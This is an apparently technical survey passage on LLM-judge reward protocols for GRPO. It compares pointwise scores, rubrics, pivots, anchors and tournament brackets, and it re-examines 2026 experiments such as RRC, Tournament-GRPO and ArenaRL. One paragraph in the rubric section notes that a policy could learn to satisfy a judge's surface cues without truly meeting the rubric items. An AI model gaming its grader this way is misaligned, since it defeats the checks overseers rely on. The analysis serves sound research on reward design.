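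Reasoning can still be worthwhile, for instance when the judge has to solve a problem before it can grade the answer. The system can then recover some of the lost spread by sampling several explanations and averaging the scores, as Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues did with 32 samples in *J1*. This takes one judge call per sample, whereas a single call is enough to get the probabilities.

### Rubrics with yes-or-no items

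A rubric limits drift by fixing the standard in advance. In place of one overall score, the judge decides whether the answer meets each item on a list, and the system combines the decisions. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, write the usual score as

$$s = \frac{w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_K a_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K},$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the item's weight.

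For the bus briefings, a rubric might have five equally weighted items: whether the answer covers the purchase price, the fuel savings and the cost of chargers, whether it is right about cold weather, and whether it fits on one page. Briefing A meets all five and scores 1.0. B leaves out the chargers and scores 0.8, and C is wrong about cold weather and also scores 0.8. D meets only the length limit and scores 0.2. The advantages are 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67, so the policy is encouraged equally to write briefings like B and C, although B is incomplete and C makes a false claim. Five items of equal weight allow only six different scores, but giving the charger and cold-weather items different weights would separate B and C.

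Scores saturate as the policy learns the rubric. Suppose each answer meets each of the five items with 95% probability, independently of the others. Then all eight answers in a group get full marks in 13% of groups. At 99%, this happens in 67% of groups, so about two-thirds of the prompts stop contributing to training.

Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that such ties can greatly reduce a judge's measured accuracy. In one test, GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite applied them. Accuracy averaged 71.3% across ten benchmark categories when the judge saw the answers together, and 42.1% when it scored them separately. On one set of pairs, PPE-IFEval, the separate scores were right 26.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A judge that always named a winner would have to be systematically wrong to do so badly, so the test probably counted many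 ties as errors.

Their remedy applies the idea of the expected score to each item. The judge's verdict on an item is the word "true" or "false", and the system replaces the 1 or 0 with the difference between the two probabilities:

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}.$$

Suppose two briefings meet all five items, so that both would score 1.0 if the judge's verdicts were simply counted. The judge gives "true" a probability of 0.98 on every item for the first briefing. For the second, it gives 0.98 on four items but only 0.70 on the item about chargers. If each item is instead scored as the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", the briefings average 0.96 and 0.85.

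Scoring with the difference $d_k$ instead of a yes-or-no verdict also reduces the effect of drift between calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a specialised judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on each item five times. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. If a probability moves from 0.52 to 0.48, a yes-or-no item loses its whole value, while $d_k$ only moves from 0.04 to −0.04.

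The probability measures the judge's confidence that the answer meets the item, which isn't quite the same as how well the answer meets it. A briefing with an excellent but unusually worded paragraph on chargers might get 0.70, while a dull briefing with "chargers" in a heading might get 0.98. The policy could then learn to make each item easy for the judge to tick off.

### Training a pointwise judge on preference pairs

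A developer can also train the judge to tell answers apart. Reliable scores for single answers would be the natural training data, but people's preferences between two answers are much easier to collect. Jiang et al. and Song et al. both found ways to train a pointwise judge on such preferences.

Song and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has one fixed score. A judge that writes a critique before each score may give a different score every time, so they average the preference probability over its possible scores. In practice, the judge scores each answer $G$ times. The estimated probability that it prefers the chosen answer is the average of $\sigma(c - r)$ over all $G^2$ pairs of a score $c$ for the chosen answer and a score $r$ for the rejected one.

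The reward for each score is the average over its pairings. Suppose the rejected answer got 6, 7, 7 and 8, and one critique of the chosen answer ends in an 8. That critique's reward is the average of $\sigma(2)$, $\sigma(1)$, $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(0)$, which is 0.71. A critique that ends in a 9 gets 0.86. In the variant described earlier, which counts only wins, the 8 gets 0.75 and the 9 gets 1.

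The method discourages both ties and drift. A judge that gives both answers an 8 gets less reward than one that separates them. A judge also gets less reward if its standard shifts so much between calls that it sometimes grades the rejected answer leniently and the chosen answer strictly. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't push the judge to keep its scale consistent across prompts, but GRPO doesn't need that consistency. Song and colleagues report that their judge beat earlier pointwise judges by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to the leading pairwise ones.

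Jiang and colleagues train two models in turn, one to write the rubric and one to apply it. A rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition. A score from the judge earns a reward if it falls on the correct side of the other answer's average score. Using the average makes the reward more reliable than comparing two single scores. If the true gap between the answers equals the standard deviation of the judge's noise, a score falls on the correct side of a single score 76% of the time, and of a four-score average 81% of the time.

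Neither method trains the judge to recognize when two answers deserve the same score. Each pair in the training data has a preferred answer, and Song and colleagues also removed the pairs in which people had only a slight preference. The judge may therefore keep giving answers different scores after the policy has converged on equally good ones, when a tie would be correct.

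## Turning comparisons into one reward per answer

Training a policy with a pairwise judge requires one rule for choosing which answers to compare and another for turning the results into a single reward per answer. Published methods differ in both, and some use many times as many judge calls as others.

### Comparing every pair

The most direct method compares each answer with every other answer in the group and counts its wins:

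$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if answer $y_i$ wins and 0 if it loses, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $\alpha = 1/(G-1)$, the reward is the share of comparisons won, as in the earlier bus-briefing example. Wang, Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in *RRC*. The scale matters only because of the format bonus of 1, which they add when the policy reasons before answering. In a group of eight, wins add at most 0.7, so an answer in the wrong format always scores below one in the right format.

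If the judge scores both answers in each call, the system can use each answer's average score as its reward instead of counting wins, which ignores how much an answer won or lost by. Aggarwal and colleagues judge every pair in both orders, so in a group of eight, each answer's reward is the mean of 14 scores from 14 calls.

However, averaging scores removes less of the variation in the judge's standard than comparison does. A win depends only on the difference between two scores from the same call, so any shift in the standard cancels, but an average score still contains the shifts. In the earlier model, these shifts add $2\tau^2$ to the variance of the difference between two pointwise scores. In a group of eight, averaging over all pairs in both orders cuts this to about $0.12\tau^2$. Scoring each answer alone 14 times would cut it to $0.14\tau^2$, so most of the improvement comes from repetition.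 Joint scoring still needs only 56 calls to produce as many scores as 112 pointwise calls.

### Comparing with a pivot

Aggarwal and colleagues also describe a method that takes less compute. It picks one answer from the group at random as the pivot, then has the judge compare the pivot with each other answer in both orders, scoring both answers each time. Each other answer's reward is the average of its two scores, and the pivot's reward is the average of all its scores.

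Suppose briefing C is the pivot, and the scores, averaged over the two orders, are as follows.

| Comparison | Score of the other briefing | Score of C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| B with C | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| D with C | 3 | 7 | −4 |

The rewards are 8 for A, 8 for B, 6 for C and 3 for D. A and B tie, although A beat the pivot by a wider margin. The judge may have been stricter when it read A, which would also explain why C got its lowest score in that comparison. Using each answer's margin over the pivot as its reward, with 0 for the pivot, would separate A from B.

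Subtracting the pivot's score removes the shift but adds the judge's error in reading the pivot. In the earlier illustration, where the standard deviation was 1 for the shift and 0.5 for the reading error, subtraction would reduce the error variance per call from 1.25 to 0.5. It helps whenever the shift is larger than the reading error. Raw scores would work as well if seeing the same pivot in every call kept the judge's standard steady. *MENLO* found better grades in the pairwise format, which suggests that this happens to some extent.

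Comparing answers to a pivot would work poorly if the judge gave verdicts without scores, because each of the other answers could only win or lose. If the pivot were the best answer in the group, the others would all lose and therefore tie.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method in *ArenaRL*. Their pivot is the answer the policy writes when it always takes the most probable next token, and they sample the rest of the group at random. They call the pivot an anchor, but it belongs to the group and gets a reward like the other answers. They point out that the method compares each answer with the pivot and may miss small differences between the others.

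### Comparing with fixed anchors

An anchor in the stricter sense comes from outside the group. Wang, Zhu and colleagues generate $n$ anchors for each prompt in advance, using a reference policy that doesn't change during training. An answer's reward is $\alpha$ times the number of anchors it beats, so eight anchors allow nine possible rewards. The same answer should get about the same reward early and late in training.

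They argue against taking the anchors from the current policy. As the policy improves, those anchors get stronger, so the same answer earns a lower reward. In their proof, the resulting instability comes from an extra gradient term that arises because the anchors depend on the policy. But GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers and never computes that term. The same answer's reward still changes as the policy improves, but if rewards fell equally across the whole group, the change would cancel in the advantages.

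Fixed anchors have the opposite weakness, because the policy can improve until it beats them almost every time. Suppose each answer beats each anchor with 95% probability, independently of the others. With one anchor, all eight answers in a group win in 66% of groups, and those groups give no training signal. With eight anchors, all eight answers beat every anchor in only 4% of groups. When the probability reaches 99%, these figures rise to 92% and 53%, so more anchors delay saturation but don't prevent it. Saturation would come sooner if the anchors were similar, since an answer that beats one would usually beat the rest.

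### Tournament brackets

A knockout bracket pairs the answers, drops the losers and pairs the winners again until one is left. If the judge never makes a mistake, the best answer always wins, but it may eliminate the second-best answer before the final. In a random draw of eight, the second-best answer reaches the final only if the two start in opposite halves of the bracket, which has a probability of 4/7, or 57%.

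Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, reduce the effect of an unlucky draw by repeating the bracket. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the answers and split them into pairs.
2. Have the judge pick the winner of each pair, using a rubric written for that prompt.
3. Give each winner one point and move it to the next round.
4. Repeat until one answer is left, then start again with the full group, $M$ times in all.
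5. Add up each answer's points and rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

A single bracket of eight gives 3 points to the champion, 2 to the other finalist, 1 to each losing semi-finalist and 0 to the remaining four. The corresponding advantages are 2.02, 1.07, 0.12 and −0.83. With a perfect judge, the second-best answer would average 1.43 points per bracket, so repeating the bracket gradually ranks it above the weaker answers. The rescaling in the last step doesn't change the advantages unless the answers also differ in the separate reward for correct format.

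In another version, the judge reads four answers per call and sends two of them to the next round. This saves calls, but the judge's preference between two answers may depend on which others it reads with them. Tripathi and colleagues measured this by having two Llama 3 judges rank three answers at a time and replacing one of the three. When the replaced answer came last in the prompt, the order of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the replaced answer came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%.

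Zhang and colleagues improve the draw instead of repeating it. They first compare every answer with the pivot and rank the answers by score. The bracket then pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest and so on, which makes it less likely that two good answers meet early. The final rank depends on how far an answer gets, with average scores from earlier matches separating answers that lost in the same round. If the best answer has rank 0, the reward is

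$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{rank}(i)}{G-1}.$$

They tried two other formats. In double elimination, an answer drops out after two losses. In a Swiss tournament, no answer drops out, and each round pairs answers with the same win-loss record. They used the seeded bracket for the main experiments because it trained a policy nearly as good as the one trained by comparing every pair.

### Counting the judge calls

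A group of $G$ answers has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Comparing one pivot with every other answer takes $G-1$ comparisons, and comparing every answer with each of $n$ anchors takes $nG$. A knockout bracket has $G-1$ matches because each match removes one answer until one is left. Seeding the bracket takes another $G-1$ comparisons. A Swiss tournament has $G/2$ matches in each of about $\log_2 G$ rounds.

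| Construction | Judge calls | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $G$ | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs, one order | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | $G(G-1)$ | 56 | 240 |
| Pivot, both orders | $2(G-1)$ | 14 | 30 |
| $n$ fixed anchors, one order | $nG$ | $8n$ | $16n$ |
| Random bracket, one order, per repeat | $G-1$ | 7 | 15 |
| Bracket with four answers per call, per repeat | $G/2-1$ | 3 | 7 |
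| Seeded bracket, both orders | $4(G-1)$ | 28 | 60 |
| Swiss tournament, both orders | $G\log_2 G$ | 24 | 64 |

Some published counts differ from these. Aggarwal and colleagues give the number of ordered comparisons as "$n$ choose 2", or 28 for eight answers. But they also state that each answer appears in $2(n-1)$ comparisons, or 14, which makes 56 calls in total because each call compares two answers. Zhang and colleagues count matches, each of which takes two calls.

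Wang, Zhu and colleagues say the number of comparisons needed to cover all pairs in a group of $m$ answers grows like $m \log m$, but their formula, $m(m-1)/2$, grows with the square of $m$. They recommend anchors as a way to make fewer judge calls. For groups of eight, anchors reduce the number of calls only if there are three or fewer of them. Their main experiments used eight anchors, which takes 64 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs. When they ask the judge for eight votes on each comparison, the totals rise to 512 and 224.

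The number of calls doesn't predict training time well, however. Despite those counts, their run with anchors took 10.6 hours and their run with all pairs took 13.2. Yang and colleagues report an average of 11.5 hours for pointwise methods and 59.7 hours for a single bracket, although the bracket needs only seven calls per group. Each call contains two long research reports, and each round can't start until the previous one has finished. Comparing all pairs and repeating the bracket four times both take 28 calls per group, but the first took 88.6 hours and the second took 73.1.

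### What relative rewards leave out

When a reward comes from comparisons within a group, it depends on the other answers in that group. Briefing B won two of its three comparisons, but the same text would win all three against copies of D and none against three briefings as good as A.

The average reward can't show progress either. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average share of comparisons won is always 0.5 throughout training. Rewards from ranks also average 0.5, and their spread is fixed too. In a group of eight without ties, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Yang and colleagues warn that the curve of tournament rewards is not a reliable sign of convergence. They use it only to check that the reward computation is working, and they measure progress on a separate benchmark.

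Fixed anchors are an exception, because the policy's answers can beat a larger share of them as the policy improves. Averages of joint scores can also rise, because the judge can give both answers a high score.

Pointwise scores have an absolute level, but it cancels out when GRPO computes advantages, so GRPO can encourage the best of four poor briefings as strongly as the best of four good ones. Developers can still use the absolute level outside the update, to plot the average score over time or to have the system skip a prompt on which every answer scored badly. They can't do either with win counts alone.

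Relative rewards can also distort the gaps between answers. If a judge never contradicts itself, the difference between two answers' win counts depends only on how many answers rank between them. In a group of A, B and six near-copies of D, A gets seven wins and B gets six, whether A is slightly or vastly better than B. This is a problem for Wang, Zhu and colleagues' argument that win counts reflect differences in quality because a much better answer beats more opponents.

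A judge whose verdicts are less certain on close pairs provides some information about how far apart two answers are, because the better answer sometimes loses when they are close. A majority vote loses this information by treating 5–3 and 8–0 as the same win. Using the share of votes, 0.63 and 1.00, would keep it.

### A ranking made from noise

Suppose that all eight answers in a group are equally good, and that the judge decides each comparison by tossing a coin and never declares a tie. Each answer takes part in seven comparisons, so its number of wins has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of $7 \times \tfrac14 = 1.75$. The standard deviation is about 1.3. All eight can't tie, because no answer can win three and a half comparisons. A typical outcome looks like this:

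| Wins | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −1.67 |

A perfectly consistent ranking spreads the wins more widely than coin tosses do, from 0 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so coin tosses produce advantages as large as those from a real ranking, and the policy learns to imitate an answer that was merely lucky. Methods that convert results into ranks give exactly the same set of advantages for a real ranking and a random one. The champion of a single bracket gets the full advantage of 2.02 even if it won by luck.

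Calling the judge more often doesn't solve this. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a split verdict as half a win lowers the standard deviation to 0.94, but normalisation scales the advantages back up. A majority vote doesn't help either, because the majority of several random verdicts is also random. The random advantages tend to average out over many steps, as do the errors from a random presentation order, but until then they dilute the signal from groups in which the answers really differ.

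Pairwise judges rarely declare ties, even when the answers are equally good, though it would help if they did. Tripathi and colleagues warn that comparing answers that barely differ produces false distinctions and arbitrary rankings. Unrounded pointwise scores have the same problem, but whole-number scores can at least be the same for every answer in the group.

### When verdicts form a cycle

A judge can also have real preferences that don't fit into any ranking. Suppose it prefers briefing A to B because A covers the chargers, B to C because B is right about cold weather, and C to A because C sounds more confident. These verdicts are intransitive, forming a cycle in which each briefing beats one of the other two and loses to the second. All three also beat D.

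Counting wins turns the cycle into a tie. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for D. C gets as much encouragement as A, despite its false claim. In a knockout bracket, the draw decides the winner:

| First-round matches | Final | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | A–B | A |
| A–C and B–D | C–B | B |
| A–B and C–D | A–C | C |

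Tripathi and colleagues looked for such contradictions on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They counted a sample as intransitive if the judge preferred A to B and B to C but didn't prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. When the criterion was instruction following, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

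A judge that picked winners at random would form a cycle in 25% of sets of three answers. A group of eight answers contains 56 such sets, so random picks would average 14 cycles per group, while rates of 10.8% and 7.6% would mean about six and four. The rate in training could be higher, because the answers in a group are often close in quality.

The number of cycles can be worked out from the win counts, provided there is one verdict per pair and no ties. In any set of three without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with $w$ wins does so in $w(w-1)/2$ sets, so a group of eight has

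$$56 - \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

cycles. The coin-toss outcome in the table above has 12. A training system could use this count to give less weight to groups whose verdicts look random, which GRPO's normalisation doesn't do.

### Repairing the ranking

Wang, Zhu and colleagues try to remove the contradictions in two stages. They first ask the judge about each pair several times and take the majority verdict, which eliminates cycles caused by occasional errors. For cycles that remain, they use Kemeny ranking, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes.

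Suppose each pair gets eight votes, and A beats B by 7–1, B beats C by 6–2 and C beats A by 5–3. The majority verdicts still form a cycle. Ranking the answers A, B, C contradicts eight votes: one for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A.

| Order | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| A, C, B | 12 |
| B, C, A | 12 |
| B, A, C | 14 |
| C, B, A | 16 |

Kemeny ranking therefore puts A first and C last, despite the narrow preference for C over A. Checking every order is easy with three answers, but eight answers have 40,320 possible orders and sixteen have about 21 trillion. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use a faster approximation. It fixes the order of the pair with the widest margin, then the next-widest, and so on, skipping any verdict that would create a cycle. In the example, it fixes A above B and then B above C, which already places A above C. They prove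 that exact Kemeny ranking agrees with as many votes as possible, but the faster method may produce a slightly worse order.

The repair needs several votes per pair, because with only one, every margin is the same and there is no way to tell which verdict in a cycle to overrule. A consistent order can also be wrong. If the judge had preferred C to A by 8–0 because C sounded confident, the order C, A, B would have contradicted the fewest votes, and C, the briefing with the false claim, would have come first.

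In the published algorithm, each answer's reward after the repair is 0.1 times the number of answers ranked below it. A group of eight therefore always gets the rewards 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, even if the judge's verdicts were random.

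## Training experiments that compare reward protocols

A judge's errors matter for training only if they change the resulting policy. The obvious test is to train the same policy twice, once on pointwise rewards and once on pairwise rewards, while keeping the judge, the material it reads, the number of calls and the normalisation the same. Three experiments from 2026 come close, but each fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Because they fail to meet different ones, comparing the experiments can rule out some explanations for their results.

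### Scalar scores and win counts in chat

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts, with eight answers per prompt. They built a scalar reward model and a pairwise generative model that reasons before giving a verdict, both from the 40,500 human preferences in HelpSteer3. They also trained the generative model, but not the scalar one, on the annotators' written explanations.

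The experiments used three methods to turn the generative model's verdicts into rewards. The baseline compares each sampled answer with one reference answer, which the current policy writes by always taking the most probable next token. The reward is the probability that the sampled answer wins. The other two methods count the sampled answer's wins, one against the rest of its group and the other against eight fixed anchors. These are the results for a policy that reasons before it answers.

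| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| 3B scalar score | 30.5 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| 3B probability of beating the reference | 31.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| 3B wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.6 |
| 3B wins against anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| 8B scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| 8B probability of beating the reference | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
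| 8B wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| 8B wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4's on 805 prompts, adjusting for length. WildBench has a judge score each answer alone. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems with known answers.

Comparing the scalar and probability rewards is the closest these experiments come to testing pointwise against pairwise grading, and the difference is small. On AlpacaEval 2, the probability reward scored 0.9 points higher with the 3B reward models and 2.6 points higher with the 8B ones. With the 8B models, it did slightly worse than the scalar reward on the other two benchmarks. Even a clear lead would be hard to attribute to the grading method, because the generative model also reasons before its verdict and learned from the annotators' explanations.

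Counting wins within the group added another five points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 3B model. The probability reward already compares two answers, so this gain comes from using comparisons differently and doesn't show whether comparing answers works better than scoring them individually.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the judge's probabilities piling up near 0 and 1 after it reasons. If that were the main problem, a judge that doesn't reason should have done better, since its probabilities are more spread out. But switching off the reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.0 with the 3B model and lowered it by 0.7 with the 8B model. It may also have made the judge less accurate, which would hide some of the benefit of more spread-out probabilities.

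### More calls or more opponents

Counting wins within a group of eight responses takes 28 judge calls, while the baseline takes 8. The highest AlpacaEval score in *RRC*, 41.3, took 512 calls per group, because the judge voted eight times on each comparison of a response with an anchor. In its abstract, *RRC* compares that score with the baseline's 35.8, which took 8 calls per group.

In a separate test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the 3B baseline as many calls as the ranking methods. The match can't be exact for both methods because eight anchors take 64 calls. With a majority vote over those calls, the baseline scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, so the extra calls account for about 1.4 of the five points. On MATH-500 it scored 45.2, two problems behind the policy trained on win counts.

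The baseline apparently used its extra calls to ask the judge repeatedly whether an answer beats the reference. If the judge is reliable, its votes then give only two levels of reward, as with a single pivot, whereas comparing the eight answers with one another can rank them all.

So the gain may come from facing more opponents, regardless of how the system reads the verdicts. The anchor runs fit this explanation, since adding anchors improved the policy at first, though the benefit levelled off or slightly reversed by 256 anchors. A run that averaged the win probability over eight different anchors would separate the two explanations, but *RRC* doesn't include one. Order effects could also contribute, because the baseline's formula always puts the sampled answer first, whereas the ranking methods randomize the order.

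A second call-matched baseline averaged the probabilities over repeated calls. The policy trained on this reward scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 48.2 on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, compared with 31.4 and 52.4 for the policy trained with a single call. Averaging should make a reward steadier, so the averaged reward is unlikely to have been much worse. The differences probably mean that two runs with similar rewards can end up a few points apart by chance.

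Other differences in *RRC* fall within that range. Repairing contradictory verdicts before ranking the answers added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 3B model and 1.9 with the 8B model. The gain from counting wins shrank from 5.0 points to 2.3 when the policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Judge training could also matter as much as the protocol. Aggarwal and colleagues also rewarded a policy with comparative judgments, and report better results than with scalar reward models or rule-based checkers. In their experiments, a judge trained on the policy's own answers led to better policies than either a judge trained on other answers or GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that they prompted but did not train. *RRC* trained its judges on a fixed set of preferences, and the two experiments described next used prompted judges.

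### One judge and many rewards for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* has the best-controlled design of the three. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Every run used the same questions, rubrics (five to seven items each), reward for correct format and number of steps, with eight reports per question. The runs differed only in how they converted the judge's feedback into rewards.

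In the five pointwise runs, the judge gave either one overall score or a separate score for each rubric item, and the training algorithm was GRPO or one of its variants, Dr. GRPO and GDPO. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GDPO normalises each item's rewards within the group before combining them, so an item whose scores vary widely doesn't outweigh one whose scores barely differ.

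The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for research reports, and HealthBench-Professional, which covers health questions. Judge calls are counted per group of eight. In the brackets, the judge reads two reports per call unless the row is marked as four. A dash means that Yang and colleagues don't give a score.

| Reward | Judge calls | Step 600, training judge | Step 600, new judge | Step 1,100, training judge | Step 600, HealthBench-Professional |
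|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 32.1 | 14.1 | – | 47.3 |
| Overall score, GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score, Dr. GRPO | 8 | 36.0 | 28.1 | 37.4 | 50.0 |
| Item scores, GRPO | 40–56 | 42.8 | 24.2 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| Item scores, Dr. GRPO | 40–56 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 49.3 |
| Item scores, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 48.2 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 35.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
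| One bracket | 7 | 42.4 | – | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Two brackets | 14 | 51.0 | – | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| Three brackets | 21 | 52.3 | – | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Four brackets | 28 | 46.3 | – | 55.0 | 51.1 |
| One bracket, four reports per call | 3 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 53.1 | – |
| Two brackets, four reports per call | 6 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 53.6 | – |
| Three brackets, four reports per call | 9 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 46.0 | – |
| Four brackets, four reports per call | 12 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 50.3 | – |

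After 600 steps, comparing all pairs had produced a better policy than any of the pointwise rewards. After 1,100 steps, the pointwise GDPO run had caught up, scoring 50.7 against 50.6 for the all-pairs run. The other four pointwise runs were still more than nine points behind.

With item scores, GDPO and GRPO use the same kind of judgments but normalise them differently. At step 1,100, switching from GRPO to GDPO gained 9.5 points, as much as switching from item scores to all pairs under GRPO. A developer who found pointwise rewards weak in this setting could have fixed the problem by changing the normalisation instead of the protocol.

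Extra judge calls don't explain why the comparisons did well. Yang and colleagues list 8 calls per question for the pointwise methods, but scoring each rubric item separately takes 40 to 56, more than comparing all pairs. A single bracket that compares two reports per call reached 50.2 with 7 calls, though each call is longer than a pointwise one.

### The best of ten runs

The abstract of *Tournament-GRPO* reports a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline. That is the gap between the best tournament, at 55.09, and all pairs, at 50.57. GDPO scored slightly higher than all pairs, and the best tournament's lead over it is 4.38 points.

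Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament designs, with two or four reports per judge call and one, two, three, four or eight repeats, and did one training run with each. At step 1,100 the ten scores have a mean of 51.8, about a point above the scores for all pairs and GDPO, and a standard deviation of 3.1. The best design scored 3.3 points above the mean. If the designs were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with that standard deviation, the best of ten would on average score 4.8 points above the mean.

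The scores also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the designs. More brackets should only make the ranking steadier, but with two reports per call, three brackets beat four by 6 points at step 600, and four beat three by 7 at step 1,100. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but with one run per design, luck could produce the same pattern. They repeated the evaluation of the step-600 policies three times, and the scores varied by no more than 0.1 points, but this measures the evaluator's noise, not the variation between training runs.

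With two reports per call, four brackets and all pairs both take 28 calls, so the two protocols can be compared directly. The two policies scored the same at step 600, and the one trained on brackets was 4.5 points ahead at step 1,100. With one run of each, it isn't clear whether brackets give a better reward than comparing every pair.

The evidence that tournaments beat plain GRPO is much stronger. At step 1,100, all ten tournament policies scored higher than both GRPO policies trained on pointwise scores. The same held for four more tournaments with a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and another four with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the training judge. Neither extra set includes GDPO or all pairs.

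### The weight of the format bonus

Part of that lead may come from arithmetic rather than better judgment. Yang and colleagues add a reward of 1 for correct format before GRPO normalises the total, so the quality reward's influence relative to the format reward depends on how widely its values spread.

Suppose seven of eight reports have the correct format, and the judge's overall scores for them run from 0.7 to 0.8. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.33, mostly because of the format reward, so the best and worst of the seven differ in advantage by only 0.1/0.33, or 0.3. If the reward is instead the share of comparisons won, it runs from 0 to 1. The standard deviation rises to about 0.47, and the best and worst differ in advantage by 2.1. Even if the judge ranks the reports identically in both cases, a policy trained on the comparison reward learns far more about quality from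 that group.

The effect disappears when all eight reports have the correct format, because GRPO then rescales both rewards to the same spread. Its size therefore depends on how often the policy broke the format, which the paper doesn't report. GDPO's strong result would fit this explanation if GDPO also normalised the format reward separately.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a format reward only when the policy reasoned before answering. Without reasoning or the format reward, win counts still beat the 3B probability reward by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the format reward can't explain that gain. The gain was nearly the same, 5.0 points, with both. The format reward's weight did matter in another test, where the policy got worse once each win was worth more than 1, the value of the whole format reward.

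### Agents whose judge read more

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues report the largest gaps between protocols. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on demonstrations and then trained it on three kinds of task: travel planning with map and ticket tools (1,626 queries), research with web search (2,216 queries) and long-form writing (10,000 prompts). Qwen3-Max was the judge throughout. The pointwise runs used GRPO and GSPO, a variant that clips the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. The ArenaRL runs used a seeded bracket.

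| Result | Fine-tuning only | Pointwise, GRPO | Pointwise, GSPO | Seeded bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research, tasks with a valid report | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Research, win rate of valid reports | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

During training, the pointwise judge saw only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The evaluation of the travel and research tasks covered those steps as well as the answer, and research had separate criteria for the plan and the use of tools. A policy whose training judge never saw those steps wasn't directly rewarded for improving them. But there was also a gap in the clarity of research reports, where the win rates were 61.6% with the bracket and 11.8% with pointwise GRPO.

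The win rates for research exclude every task on which the agent ran out of context before finishing its report. For pointwise GRPO, 17 of the 100 test tasks remain. If unfinished reports counted as losses, the win rates would be about 64% for the bracket and 4% to 5% for the other three policies.

The share of valid reports fell from 32% to 17% during GRPO training. Zhang and colleagues see the unfinished reports as a failure of pointwise rewards on long tasks. But a pointwise judge should give a missing report a very low score, which ought to teach the policy to finish. Something other than pointwise grading may have gone wrong in those runs, such as how the system scored unfinished reports.

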